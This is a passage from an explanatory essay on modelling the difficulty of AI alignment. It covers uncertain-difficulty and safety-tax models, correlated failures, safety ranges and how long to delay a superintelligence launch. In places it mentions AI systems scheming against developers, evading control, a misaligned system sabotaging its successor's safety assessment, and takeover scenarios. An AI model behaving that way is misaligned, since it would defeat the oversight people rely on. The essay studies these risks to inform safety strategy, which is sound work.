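Extra work also looks worthless to anyone confident that the field has already done enough. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. A pessimist who is sure that the solution is out of reach would value another year of work just as little. Someone who isn't sure which of them is right should value that year more than either does.

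### Difficulty spread over orders of magnitude

How wide should the distribution be? Cotton-Barratt is interested in problems so unfamiliar that people don't know even the order of magnitude of the difficulty. As a rough test, he suggests that there should be no X for which the chance of D lying between X and 10X is more than 30 percent. Beliefs like these, drawn on a logarithmic scale, make a broad and fairly smooth hump. He proposes replacing the hump with a flat box running from x, the least work that could plausibly solve the problem, to y, the most it could plausibly need. If z is the amount of work done, then

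chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Differentiating the chance of success with respect to z gives the marginal value of work, 1/(z × ln(y/x)). Returns are therefore logarithmic, meaning that doubling the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success however much work the field has already done.

Suppose alignment could take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 25, but takes 9,000 researcher-years instead of 900. One more researcher-year adds about 0.011 points when the field has done 1,000, and a tenth of that when it has done 10,000. These diminishing returns come entirely from not knowing where the threshold is, so they are a reason to favour neglected problems even if research doesn't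 get harder as the easy discoveries run out.

The flat box only approximates the smooth curve, though in Cotton-Barratt's example the two differ by not much more than a factor of two over the central range. The approximation is poor when people know something definite about one end of the range. For example, if any solution must include 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, no solution can come sooner, and the probability may be concentrated just above 1,000. A slow method that is sure to work after 100,000 researcher-years would put a spike at that point.

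When a reader pointed out that some problems have no solution, Cotton-Barratt replied that one can multiply the value of the work by the probability that the problem is solvable. With an 80 percent chance that alignment is solvable, each 25-point step above would become 20 points.

### Problem profile and competence profile

A single number for difficulty leaves out a lot. In the third essay (2025) of his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates what is fixed by nature from what people can change. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, such as which kinds of training produce AI systems that scheme against their developers, and how much performance developers would lose by keeping an AI's reasoning readable to humans. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles for which our civilisation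 would avoid losing control of AI.

The overall chance of success is then the average of the chances of success on each possible problem profile, weighted by the profile's probability. The binary model with unknown D is a special case in which the problem profile is D, the competence profile is everything up to S, and the chance of success on each profile is either 0 or 1.

Carlsmith concludes that people should try to extend competence where this adds the most expected value, which isn't the same as trying to be safe on every profile. He warns that developers who focus too much on making AI "provably safe" may neglect more ordinary methods that are easier to make progress on. He also imagines a world where a breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence that could easily take over. People who insist on being safe even in that world may end up supporting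 a highly coercive world government, which could itself do harm.

If difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, 10,000 researcher-years would give a 50% chance of success, and certainty would take another 990,000. Even a proof of safety might not make success certain. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the formal definition of safety could be too narrow and allow some catastrophes, or that a provably safe system might perform too poorly for anyone to use it.

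This argument is about where to put the next unit of effort, and it doesn't justify ignoring the hard cases. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that alignment is extremely hard, and he objects to approaches that amount to planning to die if it is. A very hard problem profile with a 20 percent probability still deserves attention if some feasible work would help.

Some work helps on easy profiles and not on hard ones, so adding all work into a single safety stock is misleading. *Saturating the Difficulty Levels of Alignment* suggests a rule of thumb: divide researchers among levels of difficulty in proportion to how probable each level is. This would at least stop everyone from preparing for the same level, but it ignores how much work each level requires. Two equally probable levels don't deserve equal effort if a thousand researcher-years would solve one and make little progress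 on the other.

### When people can tell that the problem is solved

We have assumed so far that nobody learns whether S has passed D until the launch. If people could recognise a solution, they would know when they were done, and the binary model would no longer behave like the graded one.

The field that has done 10,000 researcher-years on a problem that could need between 100 and 1,000,000 had a 50 percent chance, before the work began, of succeeding by now. If it has succeeded, more work is worth nothing and the developer can launch without risk. If it hasn't, every difficulty below 10,000 is ruled out, and Cotton-Barratt's formula for the value of another researcher-year becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)), or about 0.0022 percentage points. That is twice the value before anyone knew the result. The average over the two cases hasn't changed, but people can now spend money on more work only if it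 might help.

In a graded model, the developer would face a 50 percent risk at this point, and no inspection could change that to 0 or 100 percent. In the binary model, a developer who can recognise a solution can launch if the safety problem is solved and hold back if it isn't, which also changes how long it is worth waiting.

Failure so far can be hard to interpret. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a researcher who generates approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. Good approaches succeed at a rate that depends on the problem's unknown difficulty. A long run without success could mean that the approach is bad, that the problem is hard, or that the researcher has been unlucky. Partial progress can also mislead because, as Cotton-Barratt notes, one sub-question may contain nearly all of the difficulty, in which case answering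 the others helps very little.

People probably would not recognise a solution to alignment. They might have a test that every real solution passes, but that one in five failures also passes. If the chance that the problem was solved was 50 percent before the test, a pass would raise it to 83 percent, leaving a 17 percent risk at launch. A developer with an imperfect test would therefore still be relying on a probability, though a better-informed one. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, verifying alignment gets harder as the problem itself does. If that is right, people could recognise success most reliably when alignment was easy, which is when they would least need to.

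### When more than one system could fail

Suppose developers release two equally capable AI systems, one after the other, and the safety stock is the same for both. Each system on its own carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk from releasing both depends on why each system's risk is 20 percent.

In the binary model, a single unknown difficulty D may apply to both systems. With 80 percent probability, S is large enough and both systems are safe. Otherwise the first system causes a catastrophe, so the total risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. If each system instead has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, humanity survives both with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the total risk is 36 percent.

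| | One shared unknown | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk from two systems | 20% | 36% |
| Risk from the second once the first has proved safe | 0% | 20% |
| Total risk from ten systems | 20% | 89% |

If both systems have the same difficulty, surviving the first is strong evidence that the second will be safe, because it shows that S was large enough. Surviving the first is no evidence about the second if their difficulties are independent.

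Adding hazards, as graded models usually do, assumes that the risks are independent once S is given. A 20 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.223, and two such risks add up to 0.446, which corresponds to the 36 percent risk in the table. The Gumbel formula can still describe the total risk from two systems, but only if its centre moves up by ln 2, or 0.69 units, which is about eight months of safety research at Gan's baseline rate. Each doubling of the number of independent exposures would take another eight months of research to offset, while repeated exposures to one shared unknown would require no extra research.

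Toxicologists have the same choice of models. In the "individual tolerance" model, each animal has a fixed threshold and dies if the dose exceeds it. In the "stochastic death" model, all animals have the same threshold, and a dose above it gives each the same chance of dying. Ashauer, Thorbek and colleagues (2013), in *A Method to Predict and Understand Fish Survival under Dynamic Chemical Stress*, imagine 100 fish exposed twice to the same pulse of poison, with enough time between pulses to recover fully. The first pulse kills 50. The second kills 25 more if death is a matter of chance, but none if it depends on tolerance, because every fish that could die from that dose is already dead. The fish correspond to the worlds that seem possible before the first launch, some with D above S and some with D below it.

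In *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024) describe a similar experiment with 480 ground beetles, including controls. They gave the treated beetles up to three identical doses of insecticide about a month apart. Among beetles from unsprayed meadows, the first dose killed a much larger share than the later ones, as the tolerance model predicts. Among beetles from sprayed oilseed rape fields, the first two doses killed about the same share, which looks more like chance. Sowa and colleagues suspected that earlier spraying had already killed the weakest field beetles, leaving too little variation in tolerance for the pattern to show.

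Neither model fitted the data clearly better than the other. In a reply, *Correspondence on "Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure"*, Ashauer (2024) explained that both models can fit the same data if the tolerance model assumes that the animals clear the poison or repair the damage more slowly.

A few AI launches won't settle a question that is this hard to settle with hundreds of beetles. Suppose someone considers a shared unknown and independent risks equally likely. One safe launch doesn't change their view, because both descriptions gave it an 80 percent chance. A second safe launch raises the probability of the shared unknown only from 50 to 56 percent. Ashauer and colleagues treat the two toxicological models as limits, with real behaviour probably somewhere in between. For AI, 20 and 36 percent could similarly be limits on the chance of at least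 one failure in two launches, as long as one system's failure doesn't make the other's less likely.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems tend to fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and finds that their errors have correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If catastrophes from different systems had a correlation of 0.8, two systems that each had a 20 percent chance of causing one would carry a total risk of about 23 percent. If the first system didn't cause a catastrophe, the risk from the second would fall to 4 percent. But forecasting errors are very different from attempts to escape human control, so these figures only make shared failure more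 plausible.

Correlated failures lower the total risk when every system has to be safe, but raise it when only one of several safeguards has to work. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai also compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure conditions. A developer who relies on several similar techniques may therefore have much less protection than if the techniques failed independently, though a launch that went well would be better evidence about the next one.

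### When a near miss does partial harm

In a model where catastrophe either happens or doesn't, a safety field that almost succeeds still fails completely. In reality, an AI system that nearly stays under control might do serious damage before its developers shut it down. If more safety work makes such failures less severe, it can be valuable even when it has no chance of reaching D.

Suppose the difficulty D is known to be 90 units and the field will have done 40 by the deadline. In the binary model, a forty-first unit has no value. In a graded model where harm grows by 1 percent of a full catastrophe for each unit by which S falls short of D, that unit reduces the harm from 50 percent of a catastrophe to 49 percent. If D is unknown, an extra unit in the graded model reduces the expected harm by 1 percent of a catastrophe multiplied by 1 − F(S), the probability that S is still too small.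 This reduction is largest when success is least likely, whereas the value of an extra unit in the binary model, F′(S), may then be close to zero.

Harm won't always shrink as the shortfall shrinks. An AI capable of taking over the world might do so whether the field fell short by one unit or fifty. Partial harm is more plausible for weaker systems, which people could still stop after something went wrong.

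Carlsmith also distinguishes between good outcomes. He uses "victory" for avoiding loss of control and gaining the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and "costly non-failure" for keeping control but giving up some of those benefits. Both count as survival in a yes-or-no model. Carlsmith acknowledges that his own simplified picture has a single threshold for loss of control and leaves out how severe an AI's misbehaviour is.

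A near miss can also change the risk from the next system. *Scientific Opinion on the state of the science on pesticide risk assessment for amphibians and reptiles* notes that the tolerance and chance models both assume survivors are as strong as before, although a first exposure could have weakened them. A serious AI incident could likewise damage the institutions that must handle the next one, or it could frighten developers into taking more care. A record showing only that no catastrophe had happened would not distinguish a launch that was safe by a wide margin from one that nearly ended in disaster.

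## Is safety achieved once, or again at every level of capability?

So far we have treated difficulty, D, as a single number, which suits a single dangerous launch. But developers will build a series of increasingly capable systems, and safety work that is enough for one may not be enough for the next. The required safety stock then depends on the capability level, C, so we can write it as D(C). The shape of this curve determines whether the safety work can ever be finished.

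### Safety tax functions

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes two extreme shapes for D(C). A once-and-done problem has a solution that keeps working as the technology gets more powerful and takes very few resources to apply. Fire-resistant materials, for example, also protect buildings much larger than the ones their inventors had in mind. Here D(C) rises and then levels off. For an ongoing problem, D(C) keeps rising indefinitely. Computer security is an ongoing problem because advances in computing keep creating new ways to attack systems.

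Many problems can be solved once in some respects but are ongoing in others. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but every message that uses one has to carry some extra data. And although the work of computer security as a whole never ends, individual vulnerabilities often have complete fixes.

Cotton-Barratt measures both capability and safety by the total investment needed to reach them. The safety tax is safety investment divided by capability investment, so the tax required at capability level C is D(C)/C, where D(C) is the safety investment required at that level. Suppose $1 billion of capability spending requires $100 million of safety spending, a tax of 10 percent, and capability spending then grows to $100 billion. If the safety problem was once-and-done, $100 million is still enough, and the tax falls to 0.1 percent. If required safety spending grows in proportion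 to capability spending, it reaches $10 billion, and the tax stays at 10 percent. If it grows with the square root of capability spending, it reaches $1 billion, and the tax falls to 1 percent. The required tax can therefore fall over time even when safety is an ongoing problem.

The tax probably starts low, since a weak technology can't do much harm. In the long run it should settle at a constant level, because once people have nothing important left to discover about the technology, they only have to apply known safety measures. Before that they also have to find those measures, so Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak in between. He allows for several peaks, or none above the long-run level if people finish the safety research early.

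He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts and where the tax settles afterwards. A sudden peak is hard to pay for because the tax is an average over all past spending. Suppose developers have spent $1,000 million on capabilities and $50 million on safety, and the next $100 million of capability work will take them to a level that requires a 15 percent tax. They would then need $165 million of safety work in total, so more than half of their new spending, $115 million out of $215 million, would have to go to safety.

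A high peak in the safety tax may still be affordable if most uses of AI don't need expensive safety measures. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* gives the example of a hundredfold tax on 0.1 percent of an AI system's actions, which adds only about 10 percent to the total running cost. But developers would have to know which actions are dangerous. If they had to apply the tax to 1 percent of actions to be sure of covering the dangerous ones, the total cost would double. Concentrating the tax also doesn't reduce the cost of the research needed to develop the safety measures.

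### A contour for each tolerated risk

Cotton-Barratt considers it a simplification to divide safe from unsafe development with a single curve D(C), because some risk always remains and further investment can reduce it. He replaces the curve with contours, like the height lines on a map. Each contour shows the safety investment needed to keep risk at a given level as capability grows, so a government that tolerates a 1 percent risk has to follow a higher contour than one that tolerates 10 percent. Someone who expects developers to pay a 5 percent tax can also use the contours to estimate the resulting risk.

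If engineers understand a problem well, making a system safer mostly means adding redundancy in case of accidents, and the contours lie close together. The contours are far apart if nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose that at some capability level the difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere between 9,000 and 11,000 researcher-years. A field then needs 10,000 researcher-years to reduce the risk to 50 percent, and only 800 more to reduce it to 10 percent. In the earlier example, where difficulty could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, reducing the risk to 50 percent also takes 10,000, but reducing it to 10 percent takes about 400,000, and to 1 percent about 910,000.

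In both cases there is a threshold, and the contours differ only because nobody knows where it is. A graded model also has contours. For example, if each unit of safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk, each halving of the tolerated risk takes the same amount of extra work. But contours that come from ignorance move closer together as researchers learn how hard the problem is, and would merge into one line if researchers knew D exactly, while contours that come from graded danger would stay apart even then.

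### Where the peak might come for AI

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that the safety tax for AI will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning.

He thinks AI systems at about human level have few ways of causing an existential catastrophe. They would find it hard to build their own power base, or to secretly assemble enough computing power to run a leading AI laboratory. They could try to steer an existing AI company from within, but the company would be far more powerful than they were and could look for this behaviour.

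He expects the tax to have fallen again by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, because developers will have learned a lot from having to align moderately superintelligent systems. He also thinks it must be possible to build a mind that does plenty of useful thinking safely. The first designs may need a lot of oversight, but later research should find some that need less.

While automation still advances at human speed, no field of research can get very far ahead. Once AI is good at every kind of research, the balance between safety and capabilities will depend on how people divide up the compute. In the period between, AI could speed up some fields far more than others. Cotton-Barratt suspects that AI will automate capability research first, because progress there is easier to measure and because safety research may require philosophical judgement about which directions are safer.

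*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason. Capability researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark and adjust the training. Alignment researchers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to judge how much they can learn about it from tests on weaker models or in artificial situations.

AI can already do useful safety research where good tests exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents improved on all ten. Experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of these, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison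 favoured the agents, which could revise their methods after seeing results and had about 150 attempts, but they cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. This weakens the case for expecting safety research in general to lag behind capabilities. However, Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks already existed, and nobody has a comparable benchmark for whether a superintelligent system would try to take over.

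Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that uneven automation could instead advance safety research faster than capabilities research. His argument supports the claim that the middle period is risky, but it doesn't show how high the safety tax will be.

Cotton-Barratt's claim that the tax falls after the peak seems less secure. It requires lessons from moderately superintelligent systems to carry over to stronger ones, and he admits that a new way of building AI could make those lessons obsolete. Bowkis and colleagues also expect alignment research to get harder to supervise as AI becomes more capable, because the research will be more complex and a misaligned system will have more strategies available. If that difficulty grows faster than researchers' ability to handle it, the required tax will keep rising through the period when Cotton-Barratt expects it to fall.

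*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that no one can solve alignment once and for all. Human values change, partly because of AI itself, and agents that are each well aligned can still behave badly as a group. Even very rare failures add up when people use a system often enough. An AI that fails once in a billion actions and takes a billion actions a day will fail about once a day.

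These are good reasons to think that safety work will never end, but weaker reasons to think it will always require a lot of resources. A daily failure threatens human survival only if it could cause a catastrophe or set off many other failures, as it might if an AI could copy itself. If people can notice most failures and repair the damage, Großmann's argument fits Cotton-Barratt's mixed case, in which society solves the main problem but a small tax remains forever.

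### A moving frontier inside a safety range

Carlsmith defines a developer's safety range as extending up to the most powerful AI that they can develop and deploy safely with a given safety stock. The aim is to keep the capability frontier inside this range. In the notation used here, if D(C) never falls as capability rises, the range ends at the highest C for which D(C) ≤ S.

At any one level, then, safety is binary, because the frontier is either inside the range or outside it. But a developer who is safe now can become unsafe by building something more capable, even without losing any of the safety stock. With a once-and-done problem, this danger ends when S reaches the plateau, because the range then has no upper limit. With an ongoing problem, adding to S only raises the limit.

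Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers' heat lamp, which melts the slime safely, stands for progress in safety, which extends the safety range. Their weak flashlight, which they use to find the slime, stands for the ability to tell where that range ends. They also need the restraint to stand still until the path ahead is clear. A better lamp won't protect them if they can't see the slime or refuse to wait.

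In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith favours restraint that applies again at each new level of development, rather than a single long pause, which might be enough if safety had to be achieved only once. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before moving to the next level, and a realistic scheme would give them a way to meet it. He also thinks the standards should change with circumstances, for example if projects outside the scheme are catching up.

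There is some reason to think that frontier capabilities are growing faster than the range of capabilities over which safety has been achieved. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, but alignment has not improved fast enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capabilities. The essay also rejects the idea that alignment needs just one more clever insight, which, if true, would make safety look more like a problem that can be solved once. Its graphs show a researcher's impressions, not measurements.

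One simplification Carlsmith lists in a footnote is that he uses a single safety range, where a fuller model would have contours for different probabilities of risk. A developer would then have a separate range for each level of risk they might tolerate. In the example with widely spaced contours, a developer with a stock of 10,000 researcher-years is just inside the range for a 50 percent risk but far outside the range for a 10 percent risk. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the developer is "safe". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two competing firms, keeps a moving threshold but lets the hazard rise with the frontier's distance above it.

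Another simplification is to treat capability as one number. Narrower or less autonomous systems might offer many of the same benefits with less danger, so developers could sometimes build those instead of waiting until more dangerous systems can be made safe. Carlsmith expects this approach to involve harder trade-offs than its advocates hope. He also acknowledges that a developer who could build a system safely might not do so. One reader of the series noted that the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one it could deploy safely given how it is actually run.

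Carlsmith plans only up to the point where people have safe access to the benefits of a minimal form of superintelligence. Even if D(C) keeps rising, humans may only have to keep up with it for a limited number of AI generations, provided that the AI they have by then can safely take over the work.

### What a lasting solution is worth

Suppose that number is ten, and that each generation of AI carries an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. The table shows how much various improvements would raise that chance.

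| Improvement | Chance of surviving all ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Halve the risk from one generation | 61% |
| Eliminate the risk from one generation | 63% |
| Eliminate the risk from the sixth generation onwards | 77% |
| Halve the risk from all ten | 78% |

Halving one generation's risk adds 1.6 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, while halving it for all ten adds 17.8, about eleven times as much. The factor is more than ten because each reduction adds more when humanity is more likely to survive the other generations. A safety method that works on only one model is therefore far less useful than an equally effective one that carries over to its successors. Halving the risk in every generation is also slightly better than eliminating it completely after the fifth.

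If the only danger were instead a single fatal flaw shared by all ten generations, a fix for one generation would help only if it carried over to the others, because otherwise the flaw would cause the catastrophe in one of them. Dependence between generations could also make the total risk higher than in the table. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI helps humans judge whether the next is safe. Under this plan, a misaligned system that passed its own assessment might sabotage its successor's.

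*High risk, low reward* works out the value of a lasting reduction when there is no final generation. The paper concerns existential risk in general and counts in centuries, but the same mathematics applies to any period. If each period that humanity survives is worth v and carries a risk r, then cutting the risk by a fraction f is worth

- f × v, if the cut lasts for one period;
- f/(1 − f) × v/r, if it lasts forever.

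If the risk is 5 percent per period, halving it for one period is worth half a period of human existence, while halving it forever is worth 20 periods.

A temporary reduction in risk is worth much more if the risk later falls sharply for some other reason. Suppose the risk is 5 percent for ten periods and then falls permanently to 0.1 percent. Anyone who survives the first ten periods can expect about 1,000 more. Halving the risk in the first period alone is then worth about 16 periods, compared with half a period if the risk stayed at 5 percent, because it raises the chance of reaching the long safe future. *High risk, low reward* calls the belief in such a fall the "time of perils" hypothesis and argues that the evidence for it is weak. For AI, the hypothesis could come true if the safety tax peaked and then settled at a low level that people kept paying. Short-lived safety measures would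 then be worth the most in the years before the peak passed.

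## How long should a single launch be delayed for safety work?

Suppose a developer has a superintelligent system ready and can launch it only once. If the launch goes well, the danger is over, and if it goes badly, everyone dies. Each year of delay lets safety researchers reduce the risk of a bad launch, but people may die of other causes in the meantime, at a rate m called the background hazard. Suppose also that the system does no harm before launch, an assumption dropped in the next section.

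### When risk falls by degrees

Let p₀ be the risk if the developer launches today, and suppose that safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year:

P(t) = p₀ × e^(−gt)

This is the first of the three graded curves above, with the safety stock growing by one unit a year. A launch at time t succeeds if people survive until then and the launch itself goes well, so

probability of success = e^(−mt) × [1 − P(t)]

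Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk at the rate gP. It also has a cost, because background dangers strike at the rate m and destroy whatever chance of success there was, which is 1 − P. Waiting therefore pays as long as gP is greater than m(1 − P). The two are equal when

P = m / (g + m)

The developer should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to this cut-off. If today's risk is already below it, the best wait is zero. Otherwise it is

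t* = (1/g) × ln[p₀(g + m)/m]

The starting risk affects how long a developer waits but not the risk at which they launch. A developer who starts at 90 percent risk waits longer than one who starts at 50 percent, but both launch at the same risk. Faster safety progress lowers the risk at launch, because each year of waiting reduces risk more. A larger background hazard raises it.

Binder published a minimal model of this kind in 2021. In it, m is the rate at which other causes would drive humanity extinct. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes its optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. In our notation, the chance of a good launch, 1 − P, grows at the proportional rate gP/(1 − P). Setting this rate equal to m gives the cut-off above.

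Bostrom's own model counts something different, the years of life that people now alive can expect. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, so m is 1/40 a year. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Writing m₁ for this lower death rate, the expected years of life are

(1 − e^(−mt))/m + e^(−mt) × [1 − P(t)]/m₁

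The first term is the life people have before the launch, and the second is the life they have if it succeeds. The cut-off becomes (m − m₁)/(g + m). It is lower than in the simple rule because a person who waits at least enjoys the waiting years, but only slightly lower, since m₁ is a thirty-fifth of m.

### A worked case, with and without a recognisable solution

Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent, safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, and Bostrom's m is 1/40. A yearly fall of 5 percent means a continuous rate g of 0.0513, so the cut-off is 0.025/0.0763, or 33 percent. The risk reaches it after about 8 years. Launching then gives a typical person alive today a 55 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50 percent for launching at once. Of the other 45 percent, about 19 points are deaths during the wait and 27 are deaths at the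 launch (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding).

In a binary version of the same case, the safety problem is unsolved today, and launching before it is solved carries a 50 percent risk. A solution arrives at rate g. Once it arrives, launching is perfectly safe, and everyone can tell.

A person who waits is then in a race between two events, the solution at rate g and death from other causes at rate m. The solution comes first with probability g/(g + m). Launching at once succeeds with probability 1 − p₀. Waiting is therefore better if

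p₀ > m / (g + m)

The same cut-off as before determines when to stop waiting in the graded model and whether to wait at all in the binary one. In the binary model, the solution is as likely to arrive in the next year after a decade of failure as it was at the start, so a developer who was right to begin waiting never has a reason to give up and launch.

| Policy | Wait | Risk at launch | Chance of success |
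|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | None | 50% | 50% |
| Graded rule | 8 years | 33% | 55% |
| Wait for a recognisable solution | Until it arrives, on average after 19.5 years | 0% | 67% |

If a solution still arrives at the rate g but nobody can recognise it, the chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−gt), and launching without it carries the risk p₀. The overall risk is p₀e^(−gt), the same as in the graded model, so the developer follows the graded rule and launches after 8 years, when the chance that the problem has been solved is only 34 percent. Being able to recognise the solution is worth 12 percentage points in this case, even though it doesn't speed up safety research.

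Being able to recognize a solution can help much more, depending on what the initial 50 percent means. It might mean that launching an unsolved system is certain to end in catastrophe, and that there is a 50 percent chance that existing methods already solve the problem. If the developer cannot tell whether the problem is solved, the best policy is again to wait 8 years, for a 55 percent chance of success. If the developer can tell, half the time they can launch immediately, and otherwise they wait for a solution, with a 67 percent chance of living to see it. Their overall chance of success is then 84 percent. So recognition adds 29 percentage points if the present risk is mostly ignorance about whether the problem is solved, and 12 if it is the chance that an unsolved system will turn out badly.

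Real tests would be much less reliable. Bostrom models a developer who doesn't know whether a finished system's risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and considers each equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. After each result, the developer updates their beliefs and either launches or keeps working.

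*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares this policy with the best fixed delay in eight scenarios. In one, tests shorten the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the average risk at launch, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because developers stop waiting for systems that keep passing. In another, tests lengthen the delay from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lower the risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Expected utility (Bostrom's measure of how good the outcome is for people now alive) rises in all eight, but never by more than 3.6 percent. In the worked case, a recognisable solution raises the chance of success by 23 percent in relative terms. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but a smaller gain makes sense in Bostrom's model, where tests are infrequent and insensitive and no result can show that a system is completely safe. Bostrom also points out that tests help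 only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

Bostrom calculated the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The table gives his results for a starting risk of 50 percent, except for the 5 percent row and the risks at launch, which were calculated from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
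|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

In the worked case, the launch comes after 8.8 years at a 32 percent risk, rather than after 8.2 years at 33 percent, because the two cut-offs differ slightly. With the 8.8-year delay, people now alive would live another 774 years on average, compared with 700 if the launch happened today and 40 if it never happened.

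Launching early is best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates of progress, and with a starting risk of 50 percent even the longest is under ten years.

A long wait is best only when the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 35.5 years. If it falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 58 years, and the developer then launches at a risk of about 93 percent. Launching at that risk is still worthwhile in the model because a 7 percent chance of another 1,400 years is worth more, in expected years, than an ordinary lifetime. With no safety progress, launching immediately is better than never launching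 if the risk is no higher than 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 expected years.

(One number in the published table is wrong. It gives a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent and a yearly fall of 1 percent. A reader who rewrote the model's code found that this should be about 31.4, and the formula confirms it.)

Other assumptions change the launch date but not this pattern. If people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before, the wait in the worked case grows from 8.8 years to about 15, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait shrinks to about 6 years. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, launching immediately would be best only if the starting risk were below 52 percent, because above that level waiting raises the chance of reaching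 that life.

### Pausing at the end

So far safety progress has been steady. Bostrom expects it to come in a burst once researchers have the finished system, because they can then examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and get its help with the research. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would then slow. In one of his scenarios the finished system already exists, and the risk falls at the rates shown here. The cut-offs come from the simple rule with m = 1/40.

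| Period | Yearly fall in risk | Cut-off | Risk at the end, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 2% | 35% |
| Next year | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 33% | 20% |
| Afterwards | 2% | 55% | Falls slowly |

For the first 1.3 years the risk stays well above the cut-off, so the developer should wait. Progress then slows, which raises the cut-off to 33 percent, and the risk of 26 percent is now low enough to launch. Bostrom also finds that a wait of 1.3 years is best, although his model includes discounting, a better life after launch and risk aversion. He tries seven starting risks in this scenario, and the simple rule matches his wait for six of them and comes within a few months for the other. The developer stops waiting because further waiting has become less productive, and the system may still be far from safe.

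Bostrom summarizes his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a system with the necessary capability, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. The advice to hurry depends on much stronger assumptions than the advice to pause. In another scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5 percent of the risk in each of those years. If developers could skip those years, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to do so and still pause for 1.3 years at the end. If the risk starts at 50 percent, skipping the five years raises the risk at launch from 20 to 26 percent. Skipping them is worthwhile in the model only because about 12 percent of people now alive would otherwise die during that time. This result also assumes that the burst of safety progress would be just as large if developers had hurried.

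A pause near the end appeals to anyone who thinks safety work on the finished system is unusually productive, however much they mind the delay, but it is hard to arrange. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use up its own lead, since the pause then ends when a competitor catches up, though he thinks current leads amount to a few months at most. He warns that a government ban might drive the work to less careful places or turn from a short moratorium into a permanent one. A pause that comes too early could also make people less willing to accept another when it would help more. He lists these possibilities without estimating how likely they are, and he doesn't present his models as policy recommendations.

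### How much depends on who counts

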